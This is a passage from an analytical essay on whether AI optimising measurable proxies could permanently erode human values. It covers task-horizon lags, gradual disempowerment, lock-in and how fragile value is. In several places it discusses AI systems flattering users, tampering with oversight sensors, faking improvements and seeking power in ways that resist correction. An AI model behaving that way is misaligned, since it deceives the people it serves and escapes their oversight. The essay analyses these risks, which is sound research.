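Todd finds it reassuring for forecasts of AI progress that harder-to-check tasks are only a couple of years behind, but a two-year lag could matter a lot for the problem of proxies. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about a hundredfold in two years. An AI system two years behind on some kind of work would then manage tasks about a hundredth as long as those it could do in software. If the lag stays constant, the difference in task length, measured in hours, keeps growing even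 though AI improves at the same rate on both kinds of work.

Data from inside AI companies suggest a lag of roughly this size. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compares time horizons based on benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google have published on AI's performance in their own work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by a factor of 33 to 41 in about a year and a half. So Naam, who thinks the charts greatly exaggerate progress, and Todd, who expects superhuman AI quite soon, may largely agree about how far messy work lags behind.

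They disagree about the trend. Naam says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied, but this is only a few months of data from one company. He also discusses possible objections, including that his benchmark-based figures may use the wrong index, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Impossible tasks would lower the internal figure without showing any weakness in the model.

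Naam attributes the gap to how AI is measured. Researchers need tasks that a computer can mark as a success or a failure, so benchmarks contain too many clear-cut tasks and too few messy ones. People who use benchmarks to judge how useful AI is are relying on a proxy that leaves out some of the hardest parts of the job.

### Widening, narrowing or unknown

To say that the gap is widening, we would need to measure both sides on the same scale, and nobody has such a scale. The time horizon is measured in hours and the Remote Labor Index as a percentage of projects, so we can't tell whether going from 2.5% to 41.3% is a larger improvement than several doublings of the horizon.

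Even on a single scale, equal increases can reflect unequal gains in ability. William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, but beyond that difficulty rose steadily with length. It was therefore much easier for a model to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that one more point on a benchmark might reflect a small improvement in real ability or an enormous one, whereas one more degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature. We can often tell which of two models is better, but not by how much.

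Given those limits, the evidence supports different answers for different goals. On work that people can judge fairly soon, such as a drawing or a legal document, AI still performs worse than on checkable tasks, but it is improving quickly. That gap may be narrowing, although Naam's figures are evidence against this, and the available data are not enough to settle the question.

It is unknown whether AI will widen or narrow the gap for goals that take years to judge, such as whether a school leaves people curious at 30 or whether Bob's vote helps to create the society he wants. None of the tests so far covers these goals, and any test that produces results within a few months will probably miss them. In principle, AI could help by finding early signs of later curiosity or by arguing both sides of a policy for Bob. But it could also change schools and politics so fast that the early signs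 no longer predict anything. Newsroom America reports that METR's work on Anthropic suggests AI may already be doubling the pace of AI progress at that company. Children still take as long to grow up, so doubling the pace means twice as many changes before anyone sees the long-term results of the first.

The approval of the human judges in the Remote Labor Index is also a proxy, so it doesn't solve this problem. The judges see the finished work and decide whether a client would accept it, but they don't live in the house or play the game for a month. OpenAI's users were judges too when they gave flattering answers a thumbs-up. So far the index has mostly been used to measure progress. If developers start to train models to please its judges, scores could rise because the models have learned what looks professional at first sight. Researchers could check for this by asking the people who used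 the accepted projects, a year later, whether the work turned out as well as it looked.

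## Why the loss might not be corrected

When officials in Hanoi learned that residents were farming rats, they ended the bounty. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days, and Chicago eventually fired some of its cheating teachers. People abandon bad targets fairly often, so defending the argument's seventh premise requires a reason to expect that they wouldn't this time. To correct a target, people must notice the problem, care about it, have the power to change course, and act before change becomes impossible. The loss is permanent only if every attempt to correct it fails.

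### Obstacles to noticing and acting

Someone who has come to value a proxy for its own sake has no reason to correct it. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that this problem can spread, because the values people use to govern the economy and the state come from their culture. For example, voters who judge schools only by their marks will elect ministers who promise higher marks, so even an honest election will strengthen the proxy. As evidence, the paper claims that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and eroded trust in institutions, but this goes well beyond what the Twitter audit found. Value capture would also probably leave a minority who still care about the original goal, and they might one day persuade the rest.

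If these dissenters win a reform, other people may judge it by the old proxy. Suppose a government restricts an app that keeps teenagers awake. The company's revenue falls at once and GDP falls slightly with it, while better sleep and closer friendships don't appear in the figures. Christiano expects something similar to happen to whole countries. Some states might try to slow down, but they would quickly fall behind economically and militarily, and looking prosperous is one of the easily measured goals that the system pursues. Still, governments have limited working hours even when this reduced output, so worse official figures don't always stop a reform.

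People may also fail to agree that anything has gone wrong. In Christiano's story, they get richer for a while, and the early signs of trouble look much like ordinary corporate lobbying. Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that governments pay most attention to visible emergencies. In its imagined history of the next few decades, they send relief when an industry collapses but do nothing about the slow decline in people's economic role, which never becomes an emergency. Real governments sometimes act on slow harms. In 1987 they agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but scientists could measure the ozone, which made it much easier to agree on what was happening.

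Those who profit from a bad target have a reason to defend it. Clarke gives the example of Facebook, which knew that its handling of user data and viral misinformation had caused problems in the 2016 American election. When regulators tried to introduce new rules in 2019, the company spent $17 million on lobbying. Ordinary people may defend the target too. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, imagines a bloc of workers, suppliers and service firms who depend on AI companies for their living. People who had lost their jobs or independence to AI would oppose them, and the outcome would depend on which side had more power.

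### When a bad target becomes permanent

All these obstacles could delay a correction for decades without making it impossible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people lose meaningful influence over their civilisation, and they never again have a realistic way to regain it. The second condition distinguishes lock-in from a long delay.

Technologies can become hard to change even if nobody thinks they are the best available. Jedlička describes how railway companies in Britain fought over the gauge, the distance between the rails, until Parliament settled it in 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped make one of them standard. Once a country has built its tracks and trains, changing the gauge is very expensive. But a country could still do it if the wrong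 gauge were ruining people's lives, so this is a fairly weak kind of lock-in.

Clarke gives two historical cases that are closer to a permanent loss. Farmers arguably had much worse lives than hunter-gatherers, but farming was more productive, and farmers lost the skills they would have needed to go back. In New Zealand, each Maori chief needed guns because his rivals had them. Trade with the British made the Maori better off at first, but the British later took control through manipulation, confiscation and war. Rohin Shah thought this resembled how AI might go wrong. He thought lock-in would happen mainly because society could no longer function without AI and because the AI systems would oppose any repair.

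Dependence on AI doesn't seem to be enough by itself to make the loss permanent. People who can't do without AI can still change what it aims for. YouTube's recommendation system started out maximising clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from what viewers said about the videos, without shutting it down. A bad target becomes permanent only if something stops people from making changes like this. Christiano came to a similar view in a later comment, saying that the main cause of lock-in would be *misaligned power-seeking*, meaning AI systems that try to gain influence for aims nobody intended. On this view, proxy failure causes an existential catastrophe mainly when it produces AI systems that resist being changed.

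### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe another way in which people might lose the power to correct things, and it doesn't require any AI system to seek power. Their argument has six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
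2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
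5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they all drift in this way, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to feed themselves. This would be an existential catastrophe.

The fourth claim is about proxy failure, and most of the others explain why people might be unable to correct it. Those claims depend on *implicit alignment*, this argument's term for the tendency of economies, states and cultures to serve people because they need people's work and participation. A government funded by income tax has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, even if its ministers care only about revenue. A dictator needs soldiers, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think people easily underestimate this protection because nobody has ever lived without it.

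In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of national income goes to workers, who spend much of what they earn. Companies therefore need people both to make things and to buy them, and what people buy largely determines what companies make. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their wages and, unless they had some other income, their influence over what companies make.

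GDP could keep rising throughout. Suppose an economy produces goods worth 100 a year, of which households buy 70. Later, with the same population and prices, it produces 300, but most of this is mines, power stations and data centres that AI-run companies build for their own expansion. If households now buy 90, they are almost 30% richer, but their share of the economy has fallen from 70% to 30%. This is an example of *relative disempowerment*, in which people have a smaller share of influence but may live better than before. If households instead buy only 60, they are poorer than before, although GDP has tripled. In *absolute disempowerment*, people become less and less able to meet even their basic needs, for example because AI-run companies outbid them for land and energy.

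People can often use one system to correct another. When a company pollutes a river, residents can ask the state to stop it, and if the state does nothing, they can go to a newspaper or organise a strike. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could weaken all these remedies at once. A strike achieves little if the company doesn't need workers, and the state may be reluctant to act if most of its revenue comes from AI companies. If AI also produces most news and entertainment, people may come to think the arrangement is sensible.

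This can happen without anyone deciding to give up control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the process as an accumulation of small delegations, many of them rational. For example, a hospital might let AI draw up its rotas, then set its budget, and save money at each step. The paper adds that people may eventually lose the ability to set goals as well as to achieve them, in which case valuing itself would be at risk. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people working with AI will replace people working alone before AI replaces both. If such teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, competition could spread the problem while people still hold all the jobs.

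Governments funded by oil depend less on their citizens' work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) cites Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples, and warns that governments funded by AI would likewise lose their incentive to look after citizens. It therefore proposes that governments tax AI use while they still need public support. But the paper claims that most people in these three countries live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. Both governments spend a lot of oil money on their citizens and give them little say in how they are governed. These two countries are therefore evidence that relative disempowerment can last for decades without leading to absolute disempowerment.

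### Who would own the machines?

The researcher Tom Davidson doubts that people would lose their economic power at all. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that wages might disappear, but points out that someone would still own the companies, and by default the owners would be human. They could have AI invest for them. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give people the money. Davidson also suggests giving everyone a sum from AI taxes and requiring them to invest it and spend only the returns, so their income wouldn't depend on a new political decision every year.

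Kulveit replies that owning things may not protect people for long. It is hard to buy a share of the whole economy while technology is transforming it, because the most valuable companies may not exist yet. Property also exists only as long as the state enforces it. And formal ownership needn't bring control. Britain's tax authority collects money in the name of the king, who has hardly any say in how it is spent. A co-author added that workers who lose their savings can earn more, whereas pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. People with no wages would therefore depend much more on the state's goodwill.

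Others doubt that property would survive at all. In *Dos Capital*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compares a legal claim on a superintelligent AI to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. The comparison would fit an AI system that tried to take people's property and was strong enough to succeed, but it fits less clearly the systems Davidson has in mind, which do what their owners ask.

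Even if property rights hold, most people may own very little. Philip Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* draws on the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that rich people's capital tends to grow faster because they save more and earn higher returns. From 1980 to 2010, for example, America's largest university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones, probably because they could hire better managers and had a wider choice of investments. If nearly all income came from capital, this difference in growth would matter far more than it does today.

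Davidson agrees that economic power would probably become very concentrated, and objects only to the claim that everyone would lose it. This matters for proxy failure because a few thousand owners who still cared about more than their wealth could redirect the economy towards other goals, so the loss could still be corrected. But everyone else would have to rely on those owners' values, and people who have spent their lives maximising profit may be more captured by it than most.

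### Would truthful advice be enough?

The most powerful people would also have good reasons to stop the process. Davidson asks how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose control without noticing if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. They would be few enough to negotiate, and AI could help them reach a deal. He guesses that a future in which AI does what people want and everyone still loses power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

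Kulveit and his co-authors answered that leaders already choose bad advisers, although better ones are available. They added that some leaders might knowingly accept a bargain that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years before their AI takes over, which would pressure rivals to do the same. They also said that even people who want to cooperate may fail to agree on how to divide the gains. Kulveit also expects a government's AI to serve the institution and not the person at its head. Davidson replied that the person at the head could presumably see this coming and change the AI's instructions.

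Davidson then tried to make the best case for the other side. In his version, about 20 companies sell advanced AI, and most customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks. Truthful systems make their own developers look bad, so fewer companies offer them, and eventually even the companies' own staff can't get an honest warning. He found this more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely, partly because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that truthfulness might carry over to other subjects. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o gives some support to both sides, because users rewarded flattery but the company still withdrew the model.

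Losing control isn't necessarily bad. Davidson compares people who insist on making every decision themselves to a ten-year-old in charge of something important. If AI understood and served people's goals better than politicians do, handing over decisions could bring people more of what they value. This is a fair point about outcomes, but human influence also lets people fix the mistake if the AI turns out to serve a proxy, so they would need to be very confident before giving it up for good.

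### Would people resist?

Jedlička thinks accounts of gradual disempowerment treat people as onlookers. These accounts include plenty of feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI threatens are highly skilled, and may be better at organising than the machine-breakers were.

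Resistance doesn't guarantee a correction. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make it easier for governments to put down a revolt. Kulveit had also used the British monarchy as an example of power fading away. A commenter replied that it didn't fade quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. People who are losing power may fight for it, which makes a gradual, unnoticed decline less plausible, but they can still lose, as both kings did.

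Differences between countries may be a more reliable protection. Jedlička expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules. If so, people in one country could notice what they had lost by looking at another that had kept it, much as researchers judged England's hospital targets by comparing England with Scotland and Wales. This would help only if the slower countries weren't forced to catch up, and Christiano fears they would be.

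Societies may also be worse at correcting mistakes today than Kulveit and colleagues assume when they say that social systems serve people fairly well. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. The share of American adults with very low literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023, which could make it harder for people to recognise a complicated problem. If institutions already struggle to correct known failures, less has to go wrong before they stop correcting them altogether. But people in the United States have lived fairly well under these institutions, so imperfect correction can be enough for a long time.

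Dropping a flawed measure can also make correction harder. Between 2012 and 2015 the United States relaxed its system of judging schools by test results, which many people had criticised. Pupils' progress began to slow around then. Thomas Kane, an education researcher at Harvard, blames policymakers for switching off an early warning system. Other things also changed in those years, so he may be wrong about the cause, but people still need some way to see how schools are doing once they stop trusting the old measure.

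### Can a halfway state last?

Proxy failure is most plausible as a separate danger if AI is good enough to be useful and obedient, but not good enough to pursue what people really want. Carl Shulman doubts that this middle state could last. In the discussion below Christiano's essay, he argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo most of the harm from things like Facebook maximising clicks. If they had already lost the power to do this, he argued, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future.

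Christiano had explained shortly before why he expected something in between. He thought people would probably avoid catastrophe, so the most likely failures were near misses. In those cases, people would know enough to stop AI from killing anyone or tampering with the cameras and sensors they use to check on it. Most ways of corrupting a sensor involve earlier steps that a weaker AI could spot and penalise. He expected these defences to break down eventually, but quite late. This explains how an in-between state could arise, but not why people wouldn't use the time to escape it. Christiano didn't answer that objection in the discussion. His later view, that power-seeking AI is the main cause of lock-in, is closer to Shulman's.

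Another commenter's partial answer was that people would have to ask their imperfect AI to improve itself, and it might aim for improvements that look good to them instead of ones that work. If people could reliably tell the difference, they would have had little trouble supervising the AI to begin with. Davidson makes much the same argument as Shulman and imagines millions of AI researchers working on the problem for years, but he allows that the halfway state might persist if the problem is very hard or people choose not to use the solution.

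That last possibility seems the most relevant to proxies. Twitter could have ranked posts by what users said they wanted, but ranking by clicks cost less and may well have been more profitable. Better AI would make click-maximising systems easier to undo, but it wouldn't give their owners a reason to undo them. Shulman's objection is therefore strongest for failures that nearly everyone wants to fix, and weaker for those that are profitable or that many people have come to like.

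### What experts have estimated

Surveys give a rough idea of how seriously experts take AI risk in general. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a survey from 2012–14 in which technical AI researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at around 7%, and people in more speculative fields, such as the philosophy of AI, at around 20%. In a later, larger AI Impacts survey, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5 to 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

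For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers about particular kinds of catastrophe, including the one in the first part of Christiano's essay. They contacted the researchers in August 2020, and 75 replied. The respondents disagreed considerably about which scenarios were most likely. Clarke and colleagues warn readers to treat the results with caution, partly because the scenarios overlapped. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and everyone in it had chosen to work in the field, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

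Some people have given much higher estimates. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who puts the probability of a process similar to gradual disempowerment at about 50%. David Duvenaud, a coauthor of the paper, thinks there is a 70 to 80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. Christiano said on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, that the possibility of failing to align AI makes the future perhaps 10 or 20% worse in expectation, and that a complete failure would destroy close to 100% of the future's value.

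None of these figures is an estimate for proxy failure alone. The AI Impacts survey covered extinction or permanent disempowerment, Duvenaud's estimate is about losing much of what humanity values, and Christiano's is an expected loss rather than a probability. The people who gave them also disagree about whether AI would have to seek power for a loss to become permanent, so two experts who give the same number may be worried about different futures.

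## How much of the future's value would be lost

Suppose nobody corrects the failure in time. A thousand years from now, people live on several planets, and every institution works to raise economic output. Nobody is poor, illness is rare and most people are mildly content. But they care about friendship, art and science only as ways to produce more, and they have no realistic chance of changing course. Most of us would be disappointed by this future. The argument's eighth premise is the stronger claim that such a future would lack most of the value that was possible.

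### A disappointing future or a catastrophe?

Proxy failure could lead to three of the four kinds of existential catastrophe that Bostrom distinguishes. If people chased short-term figures and never developed much better technology, the result would be permanent stagnation. If a flourishing, technologically mature civilisation later gave up its values for proxies, that would be subsequent ruination. The output-driven civilisation would be a flawed realisation, because it would have excellent technology but use it badly. It would be the type Bostrom calls *unconsummated realisation*, in which a civilisation never puts its technology to good use. In the other type, *ephemeral realisation*, a civilisation does so at first but is bound to decay.

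Bostrom requires the flaw to be "dismal" but doesn't put a number on it. In the discussion of *Against Maxipok*, one commenter counts a lock-in as an existential catastrophe if it keeps the future below 10% of the value it could otherwise have had. Greaves suggests defining an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as humanity dying out early, or worse.

A future can fail both tests and still be pleasant, so people could live through an existential catastrophe and find it the best time in history. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* argues that getting stuck should count as an existential catastrophe even if billions of people go on to live good lives. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* adds that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one might still be far better than today, and that its joys would be real.

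A permanent loss can also be serious without being dismal. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) considers a hypothetical world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time. If the future without this government is worth 100 provided we survive, its expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. So if proxy failure permanently removed only 5% of the future's value, it would be worse than a 1% risk of extinction, even though the loss would be too small to be called an existential catastrophe.

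### Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile

In "Value is Fragile" (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the future could lose nearly all its worth if one component of human values were missing. His best-known example is boredom, meaning the wish not to do the same thing over and over. A powerful AI with every human value except this one would search for the best possible experience and then repeat it until the end of time. Each moment might be wonderful, but Yudkowsky thinks the whole would be worth almost nothing.

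Yudkowsky argues that even a very clever mind need not get bored, because boredom as people feel it is an accident of evolution. A system that only wants a high score should explore for long enough to find a good option and then stick with it, and once the desire for novelty has gone, nobody is left who would want to restore it.

He gives two more examples. In one, people feel they have made discoveries and found love, but none of it has happened. In the other, machines make real discoveries, but nobody is conscious to enjoy them. "A single blow and all value shatters", he writes in a passage quoted by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, though he adds that not every loss would have this effect.

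If Yudkowsky is right, incomplete proxies are much more dangerous. In the model described earlier, maximising a proxy drives every feature it omits to its minimum. The model doesn't include how much each feature is worth, so the loss could be as small as one minor pleasure, or it may be everything of value if the omitted feature is something like consciousness.

### A narrow target

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that only a narrow range of futures come close to the best. It measures futures against the *best feasible future*, the one humanity would achieve if things went better than in 99.99% of possible cases. A *near-best future*, or eutopia, has at least 90% of that future's value, and a *mostly-great future* has at least 50%.

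These percentages come from choices between gambles. Extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. A future worth 0.1 is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Anyone who thinks the output-driven civilisation has lost more than 90% of the possible value must therefore prefer this gamble to letting that civilisation continue, but many people who dislike that civilisation would still refuse the gamble.

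Forethought tests the idea on a much more attractive future, which it calls *common-sense utopia*. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they like. There is no war, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. Even this future might have a serious flaw that its inhabitants don't notice. They might own conscious digital beings. They might ban the most valuable experiences because these seem unnatural, much as most countries ban recreational drugs. They might also stay near the Sun when they could have filled galaxies with people just as happy.

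There is some historical support for this worry. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishments, and it often wasn't obvious to them that these were wrong. Today we raise tens of billions of animals a year in miserable conditions. But past societies also had much that was good, so they are better evidence that people overlook serious wrongs than that one such wrong cancels nearly all the good.

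### Multiplying or averaging

The amount of value lost to a flaw depends on how the components of value combine. Suppose there are ten components, such as happiness, freedom, friendship and knowledge, and each is scored from 0 to 100% of its best level. On one view, total value is the product of the scores, and on another it is their average.

| Scores of the ten components | Value if multiplied | Value if averaged |
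|---|---|---|
| All at 99% | 90% | 99% |
| All at 95% | 60% | 95% |
| All at 80% | 11% | 80% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 10% | 10% | 91% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 0% | 0% | 90% |

A civilisation that reaches 80% on everything does well on the averaging view but nearly fails on the multiplying view. In Neth's example, true value was the sum of happiness and beauty, and maximising happiness eliminated beauty but kept about 64% of the best achievable value. If true value had been happiness times beauty, maximising happiness would have left no value at all.

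In Forethought's simple model of the multiplying view, a future has five components, each with a random score between 0 and 1, and its value is the product of those scores. The average future is worth about 0.03. A future that just makes the top 0.1% is worth about 0.48, while one that just makes the top quarter is worth only 0.034. If we treat 0.48 as the best feasible value, fewer than 2% of futures are at least half that good. If we average the scores instead of multiplying them, about 69% of futures are at least half as good as the best feasible one.

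The essay defends multiplying the scores for different components of value by comparing the future to a person's life. Someone who has money, friends and interesting work but suffers from severe depression may have a life closer to an average one than to the best. This is plausible for depression, which spoils the enjoyment of everything else, but less plausible for having no ear for music. Some components of value seem to be needed for the others, while others simply add value, so a realistic rule would probably multiply some scores and add others.

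The result of the multiplying view also depends on how many components we count. Ten components at 80% give 11%, but grouping them into five, also at 80%, gives 33%. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* points out that with hundreds of components, the average future would be worth almost nothing compared with the best. With 200 components at 80%, the product is about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. It would be strange if splitting "knowledge" into physics, history and so on could make a future that much worse.

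The model also assumes that the scores are independent, but a civilisation that thinks carefully about how to treat digital beings will probably think carefully about other things too. If the five scores always rose and fell together, about 13% of futures would be at least half as good as the best feasible one, instead of fewer than 2%. But proxy failure could also make bad scores occur together, since one proxy can neglect many components at once.

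### Could modest errors cost little?

The AI researcher Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that Yudkowsky's examples all leave out some component of human values entirely. A face without a nose looks terribly wrong, but a face with a slightly different nose is still a face. Someone drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, just as someone listing human values might forget boredom, but a machine that has learned from thousands of photographs rarely makes that kind of mistake. Grace expects AI trained on human values to get them slightly wrong in many places, and sees no reason to think that such errors would be disastrous.

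Her objection is stronger against some proxies than others. A program that learns from people's judgements may get every component roughly right, and slightly wrong weights lost little value in the earlier examples. But GDP leaves out friendship altogether, so a civilisation that maximised it hard enough could make the kind of error Yudkowsky describes. Small errors also compound if value is the product of many components, as the row with every score at 80% shows.

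Many different kinds of future may also be good. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, describes the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's idea that achieving a goal means keeping many variables within desirable limits rather than maximising any one of them. A healthy person's temperature, for instance, can vary a little without harm. If a good civilisation is similar, there may be thousands of very different ways to have enough freedom, friendship and knowledge. It might then fall from 100% to 80% of the maximum on one of these without losing any value, though falling outside the limits could still be fatal.

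*Diminishing returns* would also reduce the loss from errors. Suppose the world achieves a fraction 1 − e⁻ᵍ of the maximum possible value, where g is the amount of good in it. If g is 3, the world has 95% of the maximum. If proxy failure halves g to 1.5, it still has 78%.

Forethought considers several views on which value has a ceiling, and finds that most of them make a near-best future harder to reach than it first appears. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of other civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range the value curve is almost straight, so returns hardly diminish. If the ceiling applies only to what humanity adds, it matters whether we total good and bad things separately. Suppose we do, and that a single happy star system takes us halfway to the ceiling for good things, while a single miserable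 one takes us halfway to the equivalent limit for bad things. A civilisation with 10²² star systems, of which only one is miserable, would then achieve almost the maximum value from good things but lose about half of it because of the one miserable system.

A mostly-great future is much easier to reach if the bad is subtracted from the good before the ceiling is applied. Forethought objects that this view has an odd consequence. If enormous amounts of good and bad exactly cancel out, the future is worth no more than extinction, but adding one star system of happy lives could make it mostly great.

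Views on which value has no ceiling also have strange consequences. If value keeps growing in proportion to resources, a perfect society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because we could affect about 20 billion galaxies. On such a view, we should give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction. Many people will find that at least as hard to accept as the consequence Forethought objects to in the forgiving view.

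If sheer size matters this much, the output-driven civilisation loses most of its value by staying on a few planets, but a civilisation of music lovers that stayed there would lose nearly as much. A civilisation that pursued growth might even spread further, so proxy failure would not be the main reason for the loss.

### Other people's values

If small differences in values ruin the future, then other people's values may ruin it too. Carlsmith notes that some of his friends would be happy with a universe in which people repeat the best experience forever, or live in a perfect simulation. By Yudkowsky's standard, these friends would destroy nearly everything of value if they were in charge.

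People whose values differ greatly can still agree in ordinary life. Carlsmith uses Scott Alexander's comparison of moral systems to railway lines that share a track through the city and then go to opposite ends of the region. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that we should give to charity. But if each group could rearrange the whole universe, utilitarians might fill it with creatures in constant bliss, and believers might fill it with people singing hymns.

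Carlsmith extends the reasoning to the slight changes in people's values when they read a book or fall in love. If every small difference in values is fatal, nobody can trust even their own future self. He rejects this conclusion and thinks a great many people would create a future far better than a worthless one. People's values might also converge if they reflected for long enough, though he says nobody has yet given good reasons to expect this. For now, we live together partly because no one is powerful enough to impose their values on everybody else.

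By a very strict standard, almost every future that somebody else would choose counts as bad, so we can't use that standard to identify what is especially bad about proxies. We can use a looser one, because many different human values leave room for friendship and beauty, while the single-minded pursuit of output doesn't. But if the standard is loose enough to allow for most human values, some futures that proxies have partly distorted may also count as good.

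### The future we would otherwise have had

The value lost to proxy failure is the difference in value between the future it produces and the one we would have had without it. Suppose the output-driven civilisation is worth 2% of the best feasible future. The loss is 68 percentage points if humanity would otherwise have reached 70%, but only 10 if it would have reached 12%. Fragility makes a proxy-led future worse, but it also makes the alternatives worse, so the difference between them may be small.

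A great future may be likely even if very few possible futures would be great. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because people set out to build them. Similarly, people might reach a near-best future if they worked out what was best and aimed for it. Proxy failure would then lose us especially large amounts of value, because people who care only about output no longer aim for anything else. So the better we expect humanity to be at finding and pursuing what matters, the more value we should expect to lose through proxy failure.

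### Population and wellbeing

People who agree on all the facts about the output-driven civilisation may still disagree about how good its inhabitants' lives are. If wellbeing is pleasant experience, as hedonists think, the inhabitants are doing fairly well, though they could be happier. If wellbeing is getting what one wants, they are doing well, because they want output and have plenty of it. *Objective list* theories also count things like friendship, knowledge and beauty, whether or not people want them, and on these theories the inhabitants have lost a great deal. Forethought expects these theories to diverge more as technology improves. Today, money, health and education usually make people better off according to all three, but a future society could create beings who feel constant bliss and have no friends or knowledge.

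The loss also depends on how we value population size. Suppose governments pursue population as a proxy for success and end up with 10 trillion people with a lifetime wellbeing of 2 each, when they could have had 100 billion at 50 each. The *total view* adds up everyone's wellbeing, so the larger population is better, with 20 trillion units against 5 trillion. A *critical-level view* counts each person's wellbeing above some minimum and subtracts any shortfall. If the minimum is 5, the smaller population is worth 4.5 trillion and the larger one minus 30 trillion, which is much worse than extinction, at zero.

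Some philosophers hold *person-affecting views*, on which what matters is how outcomes affect particular people. Greaves notes that it is unclear how bad extinction would be on such views, because people who never exist can't miss the lives they might have had. Extinction may not be bad at all on views that give strong priority to preventing suffering. It would then be a poor benchmark for other catastrophes, although Greaves expects people with these views to regard some futures, such as permanent totalitarian rule, as catastrophic. They would probably care less about how much more humanity could have achieved and more about how much people suffered in a proxy-led future.

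### Worse values or only different ones?

The inhabitants of the output-driven civilisation might think that our values were the bad ones. Whether they could be right depends partly on *metaethics*, the study of what moral claims are about. Moral realists think that some values are correct whatever anyone believes. If so, later generations may know better than we do, as we know better than people who accepted slavery. But the civilisation's inhabitants came to value output because institutions and competition rewarded it. That would have happened whether or not output was what mattered, so they would have to be very lucky for their values to be correct.

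Anti-realists think no values are correct independently of what people care about. They can still call the output-driven civilisation worse, but they have to say by whose standard. One option is the values that people today would hold after careful reflection. Yudkowsky judges the future by human values because he thinks we have no others to judge it by.

Reflection may not lead to a single answer, though. Grace thinks that even one person could end up with different values, depending on somewhat arbitrary details of how the reflection went. If so, later generations could have values that differ from ours and are just as good. Our descendants might find music dull but love an art form we can't imagine, and few of us would call that a catastrophe. It is harder to believe that many people today would reflect carefully and decide that only output mattered.

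### Moral uncertainty

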